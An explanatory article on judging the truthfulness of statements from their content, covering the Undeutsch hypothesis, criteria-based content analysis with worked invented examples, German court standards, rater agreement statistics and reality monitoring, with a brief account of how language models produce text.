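# Judging truthfulness from the content of a statement, and whether the method works on text written by language models

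## The idea that experienced and invented events are described differently

Verbal credibility assessment is the practice of judging whether a statement, meaning a spoken or written account of events, is true based on its content. Assessors consider which details the speaker gives, in what order, and with what corrections and gaps. Forensic psychologists developed the practice for criminal cases that pit one person's word against another's, and courts in several European countries admit the results as evidence. The practice assumes that people describe events they remember differently from events they have made up. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicate these judgments because they write fluent first-person accounts without remembering any event.

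Suppose a woman reports the theft of her bag from a café. In the first version she is remembering it.

> The bag was gone when I got back to the table. I'd only gone up again because the card machine had frozen and the girl wanted cash. This was about three. No, later, the school kids were already in. A man with a wet umbrella had asked me "is anyone sitting here?" and I'd shifted the bag to the wall side for him, which annoyed me because my coat was there. I couldn't tell you if he was still there when I came back.

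In the second version there was no theft, and she wants the insurance money.

> I went to a café in the afternoon and sat down at a table. I put my bag on the chair next to me. Then I went to the counter to order a coffee. While I was at the counter a man took my bag and left. When I came back I saw that my bag was missing. I was very shocked. I told the staff and then I called the police.

A content analyst would notice that the first account begins with the discovery and works backwards. It includes a complication the story doesn't need, the frozen card machine. The speaker repeats a stranger's words, corrects the time without prompting, links it to the schoolchildren, and admits that she does not know where the man went. The second account runs in strict order from arrival to police, and almost every sentence could describe any café theft. In it, she also describes a man's movements when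 she was busy at the counter.

Both accounts were made up for illustration, and writing the first took only some knowledge of what analysts look for. A frightened or inarticulate victim might well give an account like the second. At best, the features make it more or less probable that an account describes a real experience.

### The Undeutsch hypothesis

The German psychologist Udo Undeutsch gave the idea its classic form, and his colleague Max Steller later named it the Undeutsch hypothesis. In a 2015 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), Amado, Arce and Fariña described it as the claim that the memory of an event a person has lived through differs in content and quality from the memory of an invented or imagined event.

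The idea came out of trials for sexual offences against children. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes how child and defendant often contradict each other in these trials, with no independent evidence, and how adults tend to mistrust what children say. In the 1950s, Swedish and German scholars began to collect features that seemed to mark credible testimony. In December 1954, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that in suitable cases a court must call experts to assess children's statements, because experts have means of knowledge that a court cannot have, according to the Austrian Supreme Court's case notes (OGH, 1966). *Looking Back* (Davies and Gudjonsson, 2013) describes this as a duty to have psychologists assess every child complainant in contested abuse cases, but the rulings do not go that far. In BGH (2005), the court left the assessment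 of child witnesses to the trial judge as a rule, with an expert only where the case has special features.

The court explained in BGH (1999) why true and invented accounts should differ, drawing on reports from two psychologists, one of them Steller. A truthful witness reconstructs the event from memory, while a liar has to build an account from general knowledge of how such events go. Inventing a complicated event and keeping the story up over months is mentally demanding, so a liar is unlikely to include incidental details, actions that break off halfway, unexpected complications, or observations that the speaker reports without understanding them. Liars also want to be believed, so they have reason to avoid corrections, self-blame and admissions of poor memory, which they expect to sound suspicious. Steller and Günter Köhnken's list of 19 content criteria, which experts now use, draws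 on both arguments.

In this form, the hypothesis does not specify which features should differ, by how much, or in whose statements. Undeutsch had children in mind, but practitioners have since extended the method to adults and to other events. Official forensic guidelines in Spain, for example, recommend it for women who allege violence by a partner. Rich content suggests that a person experienced the event, but thin content does not establish a lie, since fear or gaps in memory can also produce it.

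Such assessments can carry great weight in court. Amado and colleagues cite an analysis of Spanish judgments in which courts convicted in 93.3% of cases where the psychologist's report supported the testimony, and acquitted in every case where it did not. The reports did not necessarily cause the verdicts, because other evidence may have supported the same outcome.

Another reason experimental psychologists studied content was that demeanour had proved a poor guide to lying. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) cites a review of 158 supposed cues to deception that found nearly three quarters of them unrelated to lying, and it puts people's accuracy at telling truths from lies at about 54%. In a meta-analysis cited in *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, observers were right 63% of the time when they could only hear a speaker and 52% when they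 could only see one. However, the 246 people whom Bogaard and colleagues tested did no better with a transcript or a sound recording than with video.

### Lies, errors and false memories

A false statement can be a lie, a sincere error or the product of a false memory. Suppose a woman says that a man with an umbrella took her bag in a café. She is lying if she knows that nobody took it. She is making a sincere error if someone else took it and she honestly believes it was him. She has a false memory if a friend has told her for weeks that the man must have reached across the table, and she now remembers seeing his hand on the strap.

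Psychologists raised the last possibility in court well before Undeutsch. Davies and Gudjonsson report that Albert von Schrenck-Notzing, a German psychiatrist, testified at a murder trial in 1896 that witnesses might be confusing what they had seen with vivid newspaper reports. The court rejected his evidence and convicted the defendant.

The Undeutsch hypothesis concerns lies. A witness who makes a sincere error is still describing a real experience, so her account can be full of convincing detail and wrong on the point that matters. Neither of the BGH's reasons for expecting a difference applies to a false memory, because the witness is not working to invent anything and has no deception to hide. The court concluded that the content criteria cannot separate true statements from suggested ones. Niehaus and Krause (2023) likewise argue in *Threats to Scientifically Based Standards in Sex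 Offense Proceedings* that content analysis tests only whether the speaker fabricated the statement. To test for a false memory, an examiner has to reconstruct when the statement first arose, who was asking, and how it changed afterwards.

Real cases can mix these categories. In the case behind the 1999 ruling, a girl of 14 had accused her adoptive father of abusing her over eight years, and the trial court's expert had found her credible. The BGH quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial, partly because the expert had never tested one possible explanation. The father might have assaulted the girl, but she might also have filled gaps in her memory, trying to be consistent, and so accused him of more than he had done. Her account would then combine real experience with sincere error, and she would not have lied.

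### Embedded lies

Deliberate falsehoods vary too. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* distinguishes outright lies, in which everything is false, from exaggerations, omissions and embedded lies. In an embedded lie, the speaker puts false elements inside an otherwise true account. The insurance claimant could easily have invented only the theft, while the trip to the café last Tuesday, the frozen card machine and the man who asked about the chair were all real. Most of the details an analyst would credit in her account would then come from genuine memory.

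Vrij and colleagues think liars more often build their accounts on events they have lived through than invent a whole story. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) cites two studies in which 67% and 86% of liars did this.

In Loconte and Kleinberg's experiment, 1,042 participants each wrote a true account of something from the past two years, such as a job interview or a hospital stay, and a second version of the same event that lied to gain some advantage. They then marked the false parts of the second version. These versions contained five lies on average, which made up about a third of the words, and participants said that 36% of the lies drew on their own past experience. One participant truthfully described a slow drive home with her mother and her dog, and an elderly driver who failed to stop at a junction. Her false version, written to inflate a damages claim,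 kept the dog, the mother, the traffic and the stop sign, and added a badly hurt leg.

Software had trouble telling the versions apart. The best system Loconte and Kleinberg tried, a language model they trained further on these texts, classified 64% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Programs that counted types of words, including sensory words and named places, classified 58% correctly. The best system was more accurate on statements that contained more lies. The test was hard because every text containing lies was paired with a truthful one by the same author about the same event, so differences in topic or personal style gave little help. The test also resembles the situation in many insurance claims and police interviews.

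Niehaus and Krause hold that an examiner should assess only the disputed part of a statement, and they list scoring the whole statement among the common mistakes. Loconte and Kleinberg describe an earlier experiment that offers some support, in which lies inside a true account did not differ in quality from lies inside an invented one. But the examiner has to know which part is in dispute, which is easy when the question is whether a theft took place at all and much harder when a claimant may have altered any of a dozen details.

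### Effect sizes and rates of correct judgement

Accuracy, the share of statements sorted correctly, is the easiest result to understand. Most research on content cues reports an effect size instead, usually Cohen's d. The researcher scores every statement, for instance by counting sensory details, and then computes

d = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation

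where the standard deviation measures how widely scores scatter within a group. Coe (2002), in *What Effect Size Is and Why It Is Important*, works through an example from a school. Children who heard a story in the afternoon averaged 17.9 out of 20 on a comprehension test, those who heard it in the morning averaged 15.2, and the standard deviation was 3.3, which makes d about 0.8. A gap of 2.7 points would mean less if individual scores scattered more widely. Some authors report g, which is d with a correction for small samples.

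Another common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of true statements a test accepts against the share of false ones it accepts, at each cut-off score. Smithson, in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve (or Mean Ridit)*, gives the usual interpretation of the area as the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the score separates true statements from false ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every true statement scores above every false one. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, shows how to convert between AUC and d. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

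Getting from d to accuracy takes one more step. Picture the two bell curves with their centres d standard deviations apart. If true and false statements are equally numerous, and both kinds of mistake count the same, the best cut-off lies halfway between the centres, at a distance of d/2 from each. A true statement lands on the correct side unless it falls more than d/2 below its own group's average, so the chance of judging it correctly is Φ(d/2). The same holds in mirror image for a false one. Hence

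accuracy = Φ(d/2)

For d = 0.49 this gives Φ(0.245) = 0.597, or about 60% correct. For d = 1.0, a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology, it gives Φ(0.5) = 0.691, or only about 69% correct.

The corresponding AUCs are 0.64 and 0.76. They are higher than the accuracies because picking the true statement from a true-false pair is easier than judging a single statement. An AUC of 0.64 is therefore weaker than the 64% accuracy of Loconte and Kleinberg's best system, which would correspond to a d of roughly 0.7.

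The formula assumes equal numbers of true and false statements, which is rare in real casework. If 90 of 100 statements are true, with d = 1.0 and the same cut-off, the test rejects about 7 of the 10 false statements and about 28 of the true ones, so four out of five people it marks as liars are telling the truth. Researchers like the AUC partly because it does not change with the proportion of true statements, but the consequences for the people assessed do change. The formula also assumes a fixed cut-off, and the BGH forbids experts to infer the quality of a statement from a set number of criteria. The percentages describe how well scores separate groups in research, not how often expert opinions in court are wrong.

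### How a language model produces an account

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the passage is complete. Developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and many systems can also search the web or read documents that a user supplies. Without such a source, a model that writes about a stolen bag relies on patterns learned from other people's writing, which include frozen card machines and second thoughts about the time as well as flat summaries. Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent model output that is false or has no support in any source, such as an umbrella that the model adds to its summary of a police report that mentions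 none. The term does not cover a café theft that a user asked for as fiction.

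## How criteria-based content analysis is carried out

In criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), raters look for Steller and Köhnken's 19 content criteria in the transcript of a statement. In forensic practice, this is one step in a longer procedure called statement validity assessment (SVA). A psychologist studies the case file, interviews the witness, scores the statement, and then considers whether anything other than real experience could explain the score. Köhnken, Manzanero and Scott (2015), in *Statement validity assessment*, complain that practitioners often reduce this procedure to the list of criteria and treat the list as a lie test.

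### Case file, hypotheses and interview

Suppose a 16-year-old boy with a Saturday job in a bicycle shop says the owner shoved him and hurt his elbow. The owner denies it, and nobody else was in the shop. The examiner first reads the file to learn the boy's age and abilities, his relationship with the owner, how much time has passed, and who has already questioned him.

The examiner uses the file to work out how the statement could have come about. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras (2005), in *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) in Statement Credibility Assessment*, list five alternatives to a wholly true account, which the psychologists Raskin and Esplin proposed for children's reports of abuse. In the boy's case, someone else may have shoved him, and he has named the owner instead. There may have been a quarrel, to which he has added the shove. A parent may have pressed him to make the accusation.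 He may be lying for his own reasons, perhaps because money is missing from the till. Or a psychological problem may have led him to imagine the whole thing. Köhnken and colleagues note that critics faulted this list for leaving out honest mistakes, and they add misinterpretation and false memory.

Each explanation needs a different test, and CBCA helps only with deliberate lies. If the examiner doubts that a witness is able to testify, the examiner first tests the witness's development and cognitive ability. For ordinary errors of perception and memory, the examiner can only estimate the risk from research on the conditions that produce them. For a false memory, the examiner has to find out how the accusation first arose. If the boy's mother saw the bruise and asked him every evening for a week whether his boss had done it, and nobody recorded those conversations, the examiner cannot rule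 out suggestion, even if his statement is vivid.

The examiner then interviews the witness, asking for a free account, letting the witness finish, and following up with open prompts such as "You mentioned a pump stand. Tell me more about that." Leading questions and questions aimed at one of the criteria, such as "Did he say anything strange?", can supply content that the witness then repeats, so only what the witness volunteers should count. Raters need a word-for-word transcript that includes the questions, because a police summary leaves out most of what they are looking for. Köhnken and colleagues also reject drawings and play as substitutes when a child will not talk.

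### The 19 criteria, applied to one statement

The boy gives this account:

> It was the Saturday they had the road up, so nobody was coming in. I was doing a puncture for the lady with the tandem. He'd been on about the till all week. He came out the back and said, "Where's the twenty?" I said, "What twenty?" and he said, "Don't you what-twenty me," and shoved me, and I went into the pump stand. No, he'd shut the door before that, because the bell went and I thought, good, a customer. I don't know if it was one hand or two. He looked more frightened than I was. There wasn't any ice so he gave me a box of choc ices to hold on my elbow. I know how that sounds. I had borrowed a tenner the week before and not said, so that's on me. He's all right, normally.

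The scores in the table use the scale that Steller proposed: 0 for absent, 1 for present and 2 for strongly present. Some researchers use only 0 and 1. The definitions follow Hauch's *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (2015). The scores are one reasonable reading.

| Group | Criterion | What the rater looks for | In the boy's statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
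| General characteristics | 1. Logical structure | An account that holds together | The closing door explains the bell | 2 |
| | 2. Unstructured production | Events out of order that still fit together | The door comes after the shove | 1 |
| | 3. Quantity of details | People, places, objects, circumstances | Pump stand, puncture, till | 1 |
| Specific contents | 4. Contextual embedding | Links to routines and other events | Roadworks, an empty shop | 2 |
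| | 5. Descriptions of interactions | Action and reaction between the two people | Question, answer, shove, fall | 2 |
| | 6. Reproduction of conversation | Speech repeated word for word | "Don't you what-twenty me" | 2 |
| | 7. Unexpected complications | Something that interrupts the event | None | 0 |
| Peculiarities of contents | 8. Unusual details | Odd but possible details | Choc ices on the elbow | 2 |
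| | 9. Superfluous details | Details irrelevant to the accusation | The lady with the tandem | 1 |
| | 10. Details misunderstood | Accurate description of something the witness does not understand | None (a small child might say that a burglar "tickled" a lock) | 0 |
| | 11. Related external associations | A separate but related episode with the accused | Remarks about the till all week | 1 |
| | 12. Own mental state | The witness's thoughts and feelings at the time | "I thought, good, a customer" | 1 |
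| | 13. Perpetrator's mental state | Thoughts and feelings the witness attributes to the accused | "More frightened than I was" | 1 |
| Motivation-related contents | 14. Spontaneous corrections | Unprompted corrections or additions | "No, he'd shut the door before that" | 2 |
| | 15. Admitting lack of memory | "I don't know" or "I can't remember" | One hand or two | 1 |
| | 16. Raising doubts | Worry that the account sounds implausible | "I know how that sounds" | 1 |
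| | 17. Self-deprecation | Details that count against the witness | The borrowed tenner | 2 |
| | 18. Pardoning the perpetrator | Excuses for the accused, or restraint in accusing | "He's all right, normally" | 1 |
| Offence-specific elements | 19. Details characteristic of the offence | Correct details of such offences that few people know | None | 0 |

The total is 23 out of a possible 38, for an event that never happened, since the boy and the shop are fictional.

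The first 13 criteria mostly rest on the argument about memory and mental effort that the BGH adopted. For example, a boy who remembers the afternoon can mention the bell because he heard it. A boy who is inventing the story has to make the bell fit the rest of it, and it fits only if the door was open earlier and he was hoping for customers.

Criteria 14 to 18 assume that liars want to look credible, so someone making a false accusation would be expected to leave out the borrowed tenner and the kind word about the owner. Criterion 19 depends instead on what the general public does not know about a type of offence. Hauch found that most researchers omit this criterion when they study anything other than sexual abuse.

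The memory argument is weak when the liar has something similar to remember, such as a shove from an earlier employer. The credibility argument is weak when the liar does not share the usual ideas of what sounds suspicious. Anyone who has read the list of criteria can very easily add "I don't know if it was one hand or two", but the details about the door and the bell take more work to add.

### Other explanations for the score

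After scoring, the examiner considers whether this boy could have given the same account if the event had not happened. That depends on his verbal skill, imagination and intelligence, on what he knows about such incidents, and on how complicated the event was. Mentioning the choc ices is weaker evidence if the boy writes short stories than if he struggles to describe his own holiday.

The comparison can also count against a witness. Hauch describes the trial of Jörg Kachelmann, a well-known German weather presenter whom a former partner accused of rape in 2010. Two forensic psychologists assessed her statement, and both concluded it was probably not based on real experience. According to press reports, one reason was that she described the alleged rape in less detail than they would expect from how she usually recounted events. Nobody could prove or disprove the accusation, and the court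 acquitted him in 2011.

The remaining checks make up the Validity Checklist, which Godoy-Cervera and Higueras describe under four headings:

- psychological characteristics, including whether the witness's language and emotion are appropriate and how easily others can influence the witness
- the interview, including any leading or coercive questions
- motives for a false accusation, including pressure from other people and the setting in which the witness first made it
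- the investigation, meaning how well the statement fits earlier statements, medical reports and other findings

In the boy's case, the missing twenty pounds belongs under motive. If he told a friend that evening that he had slipped, that belongs under the last heading. The examiner then grades the statement on a five-step scale from "credible" through "indeterminate" to "not credible". The checklist has no agreed weights either, so two examiners could score all 19 criteria identically and still reach different conclusions.

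### Why the total has no fixed meaning

CBCA has no norms like those that let a psychologist compare an intelligence test score with the scores of other people of the same age, and researchers have not agreed on how many criteria a credible statement should contain. Landry and Brigham proposed five. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras report that when Ruby and Brigham tried that rule in 1998, it accepted 89% of the true accounts but also 92% of the false ones. With equal numbers of each, the rule would classify 48.5% correctly, slightly below chance. Stricter cut-offs of six or seven criteria accepted fewer false accounts but rejected more true ones.

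Adding up the criteria also treats them as equal, although some appear far more often than others. In the studies that Hauch collected, logical structure had an average frequency of 0.79 on a scale from 0 (never present) to 1 (always present), while misunderstood details had an average of 0.02. Köhnken and colleagues object that a total would make sense only if each criterion counted equally across cases and witnesses, which nobody has shown.

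Factors unrelated to truth also affect the total. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras describe an experiment by Santtila and colleagues in which 68 children aged 7 to 14 each told one true and one false story about themselves. The children's age and verbal ability and the interviewer's manner affected how many criteria appeared in both true and false stories. In another experiment, with 94 children, scores depended more on whether the kind of event was familiar than on whether it had happened. A child who invents a visit to the dentist may therefore score higher than one who truthfully describes something unfamiliar. Ruby and Brigham found that the criteria that marked true accounts differed between black and white speakers, which makes it even harder to justify a single cut-off for everyone.

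Coaching is a more direct threat, because the criteria are in books and on the internet. In experiments by Vrij and colleagues, people who had learned the criteria beforehand scored higher, and liars among them could give statements that looked true. To guard against this, SVA examiners investigate who has spoken to the witness and what they said. Köhnken and colleagues hold that CBCA no longer applies once an examiner finds signs of such training. That rule helps when a parent or lawyer has left traces of coaching, but much less when a witness has read about the criteria alone.

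### Agreement between raters

A criterion can hardly help a court if two trained people cannot agree on whether a transcript contains it. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2017), in *Can credibility criteria be assessed reliably?*, pooled 82 tests of agreement and found that agreement was acceptable for most criteria on every measure except Cohen's kappa. Hauch's dissertation contains an earlier version of the analysis, based on 52 reports in English and 22 in German, with results for each criterion.

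The choice of measure matters a good deal. Percentage agreement is the share of statements on which two raters make the same decision, and it can look high when they agree on nothing of interest. Suppose each of two raters finds a misunderstood detail in 2 statements out of 100, but never in the same one. They still agree on the other 96. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

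Two raters who each mark 2% of statements at random would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of them on average. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02, which means no agreement beyond chance. The third measure in the table, Pearson's r, is a correlation from −1 to 1 that shows whether statements scored high by one rater are also scored high by the other.

| Criterion | Pearson's r | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa |
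|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logical structure | .69 | 79 | .35 |
| 2. Unstructured production | .46 | 70 | .32 |
| 3. Quantity of details | .73 | 70 | .45 |
| 4. Contextual embedding | .71 | 68 | .45 |
| 5. Descriptions of interactions | .65 | 77 | .45 |
| 6. Reproduction of conversation | .86 | 77 | .57 |
| 7. Unexpected complications | .64 | 79 | .45 |
| 8. Unusual details | .62 | 73 | .45 |
| 9. Superfluous details | .52 | 71 | .44 |
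| 10. Details misunderstood | .81 | 93 | .42 |
| 11. Related external associations | .67 | 83 | .41 |
| 12. Own mental state | .79 | 73 | .52 |
| 13. Perpetrator's mental state | .76 | 81 | .51 |
| 14. Spontaneous corrections | .60 | 71 | .39 |
| 15. Admitting lack of memory | .78 | 70 | .54 |
| 16. Raising doubts | .73 | 90 | .43 |
| 17. Self-deprecation | .79 | 86 | .57 |
| 18. Pardoning the perpetrator | .72 | 80 | .51 |
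| 19. Details characteristic of the offence | .71 | 75 | .30 |

Raters agree well on repeated conversation because quotations are easy to recognise. Measured by correlation, agreement is lowest for unstructured production, probably because raters have to find an account disordered and coherent at the same time. They also have trouble telling unusual details from superfluous ones, since a detail such as a box of choc ices could count as either. Kappa values between .41 and .60 are commonly classed as moderate, but Hauch considers the values too low for forensic use.

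Agreement between raters varied widely from study to study. For quantity of details, correlations in single studies ranged from −.65 to .99, and the average for offence-specific details comes from only seven tests. Agreement measured by correlation was higher for most criteria in studies of real cases and significant life events than in laboratory experiments. Raters with fuller training agreed better on ten criteria and worse on four. Of the 54 studies that reported who the raters were, 40 used students, so the averages are weaker evidence of how well experienced court experts agree.

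Raters agreed most closely on total scores, with a correlation of .90, but Hauch and colleagues decline to interpret that figure and advise against using such totals. Raters can reach the same total while disagreeing about individual criteria. For example, a second rater might count the bell in the boy's statement as an unexpected complication, which adds a point, and treat the remarks about the till as part of the same quarrel, which removes one. Both raters would arrive at 23 despite disagreeing about two criteria. Two raters could even find five criteria each and have none in common.

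### The German standards of 1999

The BGH made much of this procedure binding on experts in its 1999 judgment. An expert has to assess whether a particular statement describes something the witness experienced, not whether the witness is generally truthful. The expert first assumes that the statement is untrue, which the court calls the null hypothesis. The expert then considers how an untrue statement could realistically have arisen, given the investigation so far. If none of these explanations fits the facts, the expert rejects the starting assumption and treats the statement as true.

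For the later steps, the judgment requires an expert to compare what the witness said on different occasions, allowing for the ordinary uncertainty of memory, and to consider the witness's abilities and experience. Evidence of a motive to accuse someone does not prove that the accusation is false. When the defence raises specific, reasoned objections to an expert's report, the trial court has to answer them. The court in Ansbach had replied only that its expert was careful and experienced.

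The BGH conceded that each criterion taken singly is only slightly better than chance. It argued that all of them together are much stronger evidence, because the errors in the separate indicators partly cancel out. Statisticians call this aggregation, and the usual formula shows what it requires. If k criteria each separate true from false statements by the same effect size d, and any two of them correlate at r within each group, their sum separates the groups by

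D = d√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

Summing the criteria helps less when they share sources of error. For illustration, if 16 criteria each have d = 0.2, each alone would classify about 54% of statements correctly. If their errors are independent (r = 0), the sum has D = 0.8 and classifies about 66% correctly. If their errors correlate at r = 0.2, D falls to 0.4 and accuracy to about 58%. Some correlation is likely, since a talkative witness will tend to score higher across the criteria.

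### The dispute over the starting assumption

The judgment followed the Worms trials of 1994 to 1997, a scandal over child abuse cases. Niehaus and Krause recount that investigators in those cases had used unsound methods to examine suspicions. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court considered the same questions, and SVA became the accepted method in both countries. Criticism has grown in recent years. A prominent example in Germany is *Expertise Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, a report for the country's independent commissioner on child sexual abuse.

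Fegert, Gerke and colleagues (2025), in *Der Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) ging bei der Bewertung der Treffsicherheit der Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, defend that report, which they wrote. They say that people who were abused as children often experience the null hypothesis as a declaration of mistrust. Their main objection is to the court's reasoning. Fiedler, one of the two psychologists who advised the BGH, had recommended combining many well-chosen indicators, and had warned that testing one favoured hypothesis can bias the result. He cited an experiment in which people checking for a lie tended to judge statements false, while people checking for truth tended to judge the same statements true. According to Fegert and colleagues, the BGH took from this advice the mathematical argument that errors average out when indicators are combined. It then applied that argument to a procedure that doesn't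 combine indicators, because the examiner tries to eliminate one explanation after another.

The objection has merit, because the court also forbade experts to count criteria towards a threshold. An expert can still weigh 19 features by judgement, but the formula then doesn't guarantee that the weighing works well. Fiedler had also pointed out that nobody had studied aggregation in forensic settings.

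Renate Volbert and eight co-authors defend the method in a reply, arguing that the starting assumption fits the presumption of innocence because it guards against accepting a false accusation as true. They also cite a 2000 ruling in which the BGH explained that the hypotheses are only steps in the expert's thinking. Fegert and colleagues answer that the presumption of innocence governs the verdict, not how a judge weighs a single piece of evidence. They add that courts outside criminal law now also follow the 1999 judgment. The defence looks weakest in those courts, because a person who claims compensation for abuse is not asking the court to punish anyone.

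If the boy's mother did question him every evening, the examiner cannot reject the suggestion hypothesis and so cannot confirm the statement. The shove may still have happened. A court that reads "hypothesis not rejected" as "statement false" has misunderstood the report, and Volbert's group accepts that some experts' reports contain wording that contradicts the method's logic. Both sides agree that the assessment is a qualitative judgement about an individual case. Volbert's group would drop the term "null hypothesis" when explaining the procedure to witnesses, while Fegert and colleagues would drop it altogether.

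Other critics say that SVA hands the judge's work to psychologists, that its error rates are too high, and that it disadvantages young children, people with intellectual disabilities and traumatised witnesses. Niehaus and Krause reply that much of this confuses SVA with CBCA. The error rates come from studies in which raters saw written statements with no information about the person or the case, while an examiner in a real case compares the statement with what that witness is capable of. They add that CBCA is clearly better than intuition and that nobody has proposed a better alternative.

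Köhnken and colleagues make a fair point about the error rates. They acknowledge that much of the accuracy research has tested CBCA and not the whole SVA procedure. But if those results do not apply to SVA, there is little direct evidence of how often a full assessment is right.

### Courts in the United States

American courts have been reluctant to admit CBCA testimony. *Is It Science or Storytime?* (Boals, 2023) cites two Texas appeals. In *Salazar v. State* (2004), the expert had admitted that the relevant scientific community did not generally accept CBCA and that the potential for error was still great. The court held the testimony inadmissible. In *Winsett v. State* (2017), the court again excluded CBCA testimony and called its methods inappropriate for American forensic interviews. Judges also worry that an expert who vouches for a witness takes over the jury's task.

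Boals argues that courts should admit expert testimony based on SVA in child sexual assault cases, because jurors are poor judges of credibility and cross-examination, the usual safeguard, works badly with a frightened child who agrees with questions she does not understand. Boals also argues that SVA meets the federal standard for reliable expert evidence, and that the jury would remain free to disregard the expert. The claim of reliability is hard to accept because the kappa values are low and the full procedure has no known error rate, and error rates are among the factors American judges consider when they apply that standard.

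## Reality monitoring and the traces that perception leaves in memory

Reality monitoring, the other well-known source of content cues, grew out of laboratory research on how people know whether they saw something or only imagined it, whereas CBCA grew out of court cases. In her column *Reality Monitoring*, the psychologist Marcia Johnson recalls that she and John Bransford read people a short story in which a spy throws a secret document into a fireplace. Many listeners later believed they had heard that the spy burned the document, although there may have been no fire. This made Johnson wonder what keeps people from drifting into fabrication if the mind adds material so readily.

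Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that memories of perceived events should contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time than memories of imagined events, because perceived events enter memory through the senses. Memories of imagined events should contain more traces of the thinking that produced them, which Johnson and Raye called cognitive operations. Later researchers added feelings to the signs of a real event. If a man who wonders whether he locked his front door remembers the cold key and the neighbour's light coming on, that suggests he did. If he remembers only telling himself to lock it, he may not have done so.

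The theory concerns averages, and people can mistake an imagined event for a real one when they imagined it in unusual detail. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded participants tasted four common fruits and imagined the taste of four others, concentrating on either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. A week later they could tell which fruits they had tasted and which they had imagined, except that they tended to think they had tasted the fruits they had imagined in most detail.

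### From one's own memory to another person's words

Johnson and her colleagues measured these differences with a 39-item questionnaire on which people rated their own memories. A police officer or judge has only the speaker's words. The speaker may remember the colour of an umbrella and not mention it, or may lack the vocabulary to describe a vivid memory. The officer or judge also has to compare strangers, some of whom describe everything in more detail than others, whereas a person sorting their own memories compares them only with each other.

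The theory is also harder to apply to lies, because it was about people who honestly confuse imagined events with real ones. A liar knows that the event did not happen and can invent sensory details, such as the colour of an umbrella. A liar who makes up the story on the spot may not even have a memory of imagining the event.

Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, tested whether an outsider can apply reality monitoring to another person's memories, using sincere speakers. They showed 175 students slides of a road accident. Some saw a yield sign at a junction, while others saw the same junction without the sign and then read a question that mentioned one. Later, 89 students said they remembered the sign and described it, of whom 68 had seen it and 21 had not.

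As expected, students who had seen the sign mentioned sensory features such as its colour more often than those who had not (41% against 19%), and mentioned their own thinking less often (3% against 29%). One student who had not seen it wrote, "After seeing the question, the answer I gave was more of an 'immediate' impression". The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they mentioned the sign's position. In an equal mix of the two kinds of description, about two thirds of those with a sensory detail would come from people who had seen the sign. But most people who had seen it gave no sensory detail, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that a person did not see it.

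Untrained judges who read these descriptions classified about 60% correctly. In a second test, telling judges about the differences raised their accuracy on false memories from 50% to 60% but left their accuracy on real ones at 63%. With descriptions of a different sign, judges given the same hints were right about 57% of the real memories and 52% of the false ones, little better than guessing.

*Could you tell the difference between a person's memory and their imagination?* (Jarrett, 2015) describes a similar experiment by Arlo Clark-Foos and colleagues. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects such as a boat, or imagined the objects, and then wrote about them from memory. Judges correctly identified 63% of the descriptions of seen objects and 57% of the descriptions of imagined ones. The researchers compared the texts on 40 dimensions and found few differences, some of which were the opposite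 of what the theory predicts. Descriptions of imagined objects mentioned more sounds and locations, perhaps because the pictures had included neither.

### The eight criteria and how well they work

In 1992 María Alonso-Quecuty applied the theory to true and false statements. The list that many researchers now use came from Siegfried Sporer and Küpper, who gave a version of Johnson's questionnaire to 100 people and sorted the questions into eight groups, putting together those that people tended to answer alike. Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, point out that this was a small sample for the purpose, that Sporer and Küpper adjusted the groups to fit the theory, and that one group, realism, was based on a single question. Other researchers use shorter lists, and there is no standard version.

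Gancedo and colleagues pooled 251 effect sizes from 40 studies that compared accounts of perceived and invented events. The table gives the average effect size (d) for each criterion, with made-up examples from the café theft. A positive d means the feature was more common in accounts of perceived events. The last column converts d into the share of accounts that a judge using only that criterion would sort correctly if half the accounts were true.

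| Criterion | What the rater looks for | Example | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A sharp, vivid account | "I can still see the ring his cup left on the table" | 0.36 | 57% |
| Sensory information | Sights, sounds, smells, tastes, touch | "His umbrella dripped on my shoe" | 0.36 | 57% |
| Spatial information | Places and positions | "The bag was on the wall side" | 0.25 | 55% |
| Time information | When things happened, and in what order | "The school kids were already in" | 0.51 | 60% |
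| Affective information | Feelings during the event | "It annoyed me to move my coat" | 0.02 | 50% |
| Reconstructability | Enough information to piece the event together | Table, counter, frozen card machine, cash, table again | 0.44 | 59% |
| Realism | A plausible story that makes sense | A thief takes an unattended bag from a busy room | 0.42 | 58% |
| Cognitive operations | Traces of thinking and inference | "It must have been him, because nobody else came near" | −0.11 | 52% |

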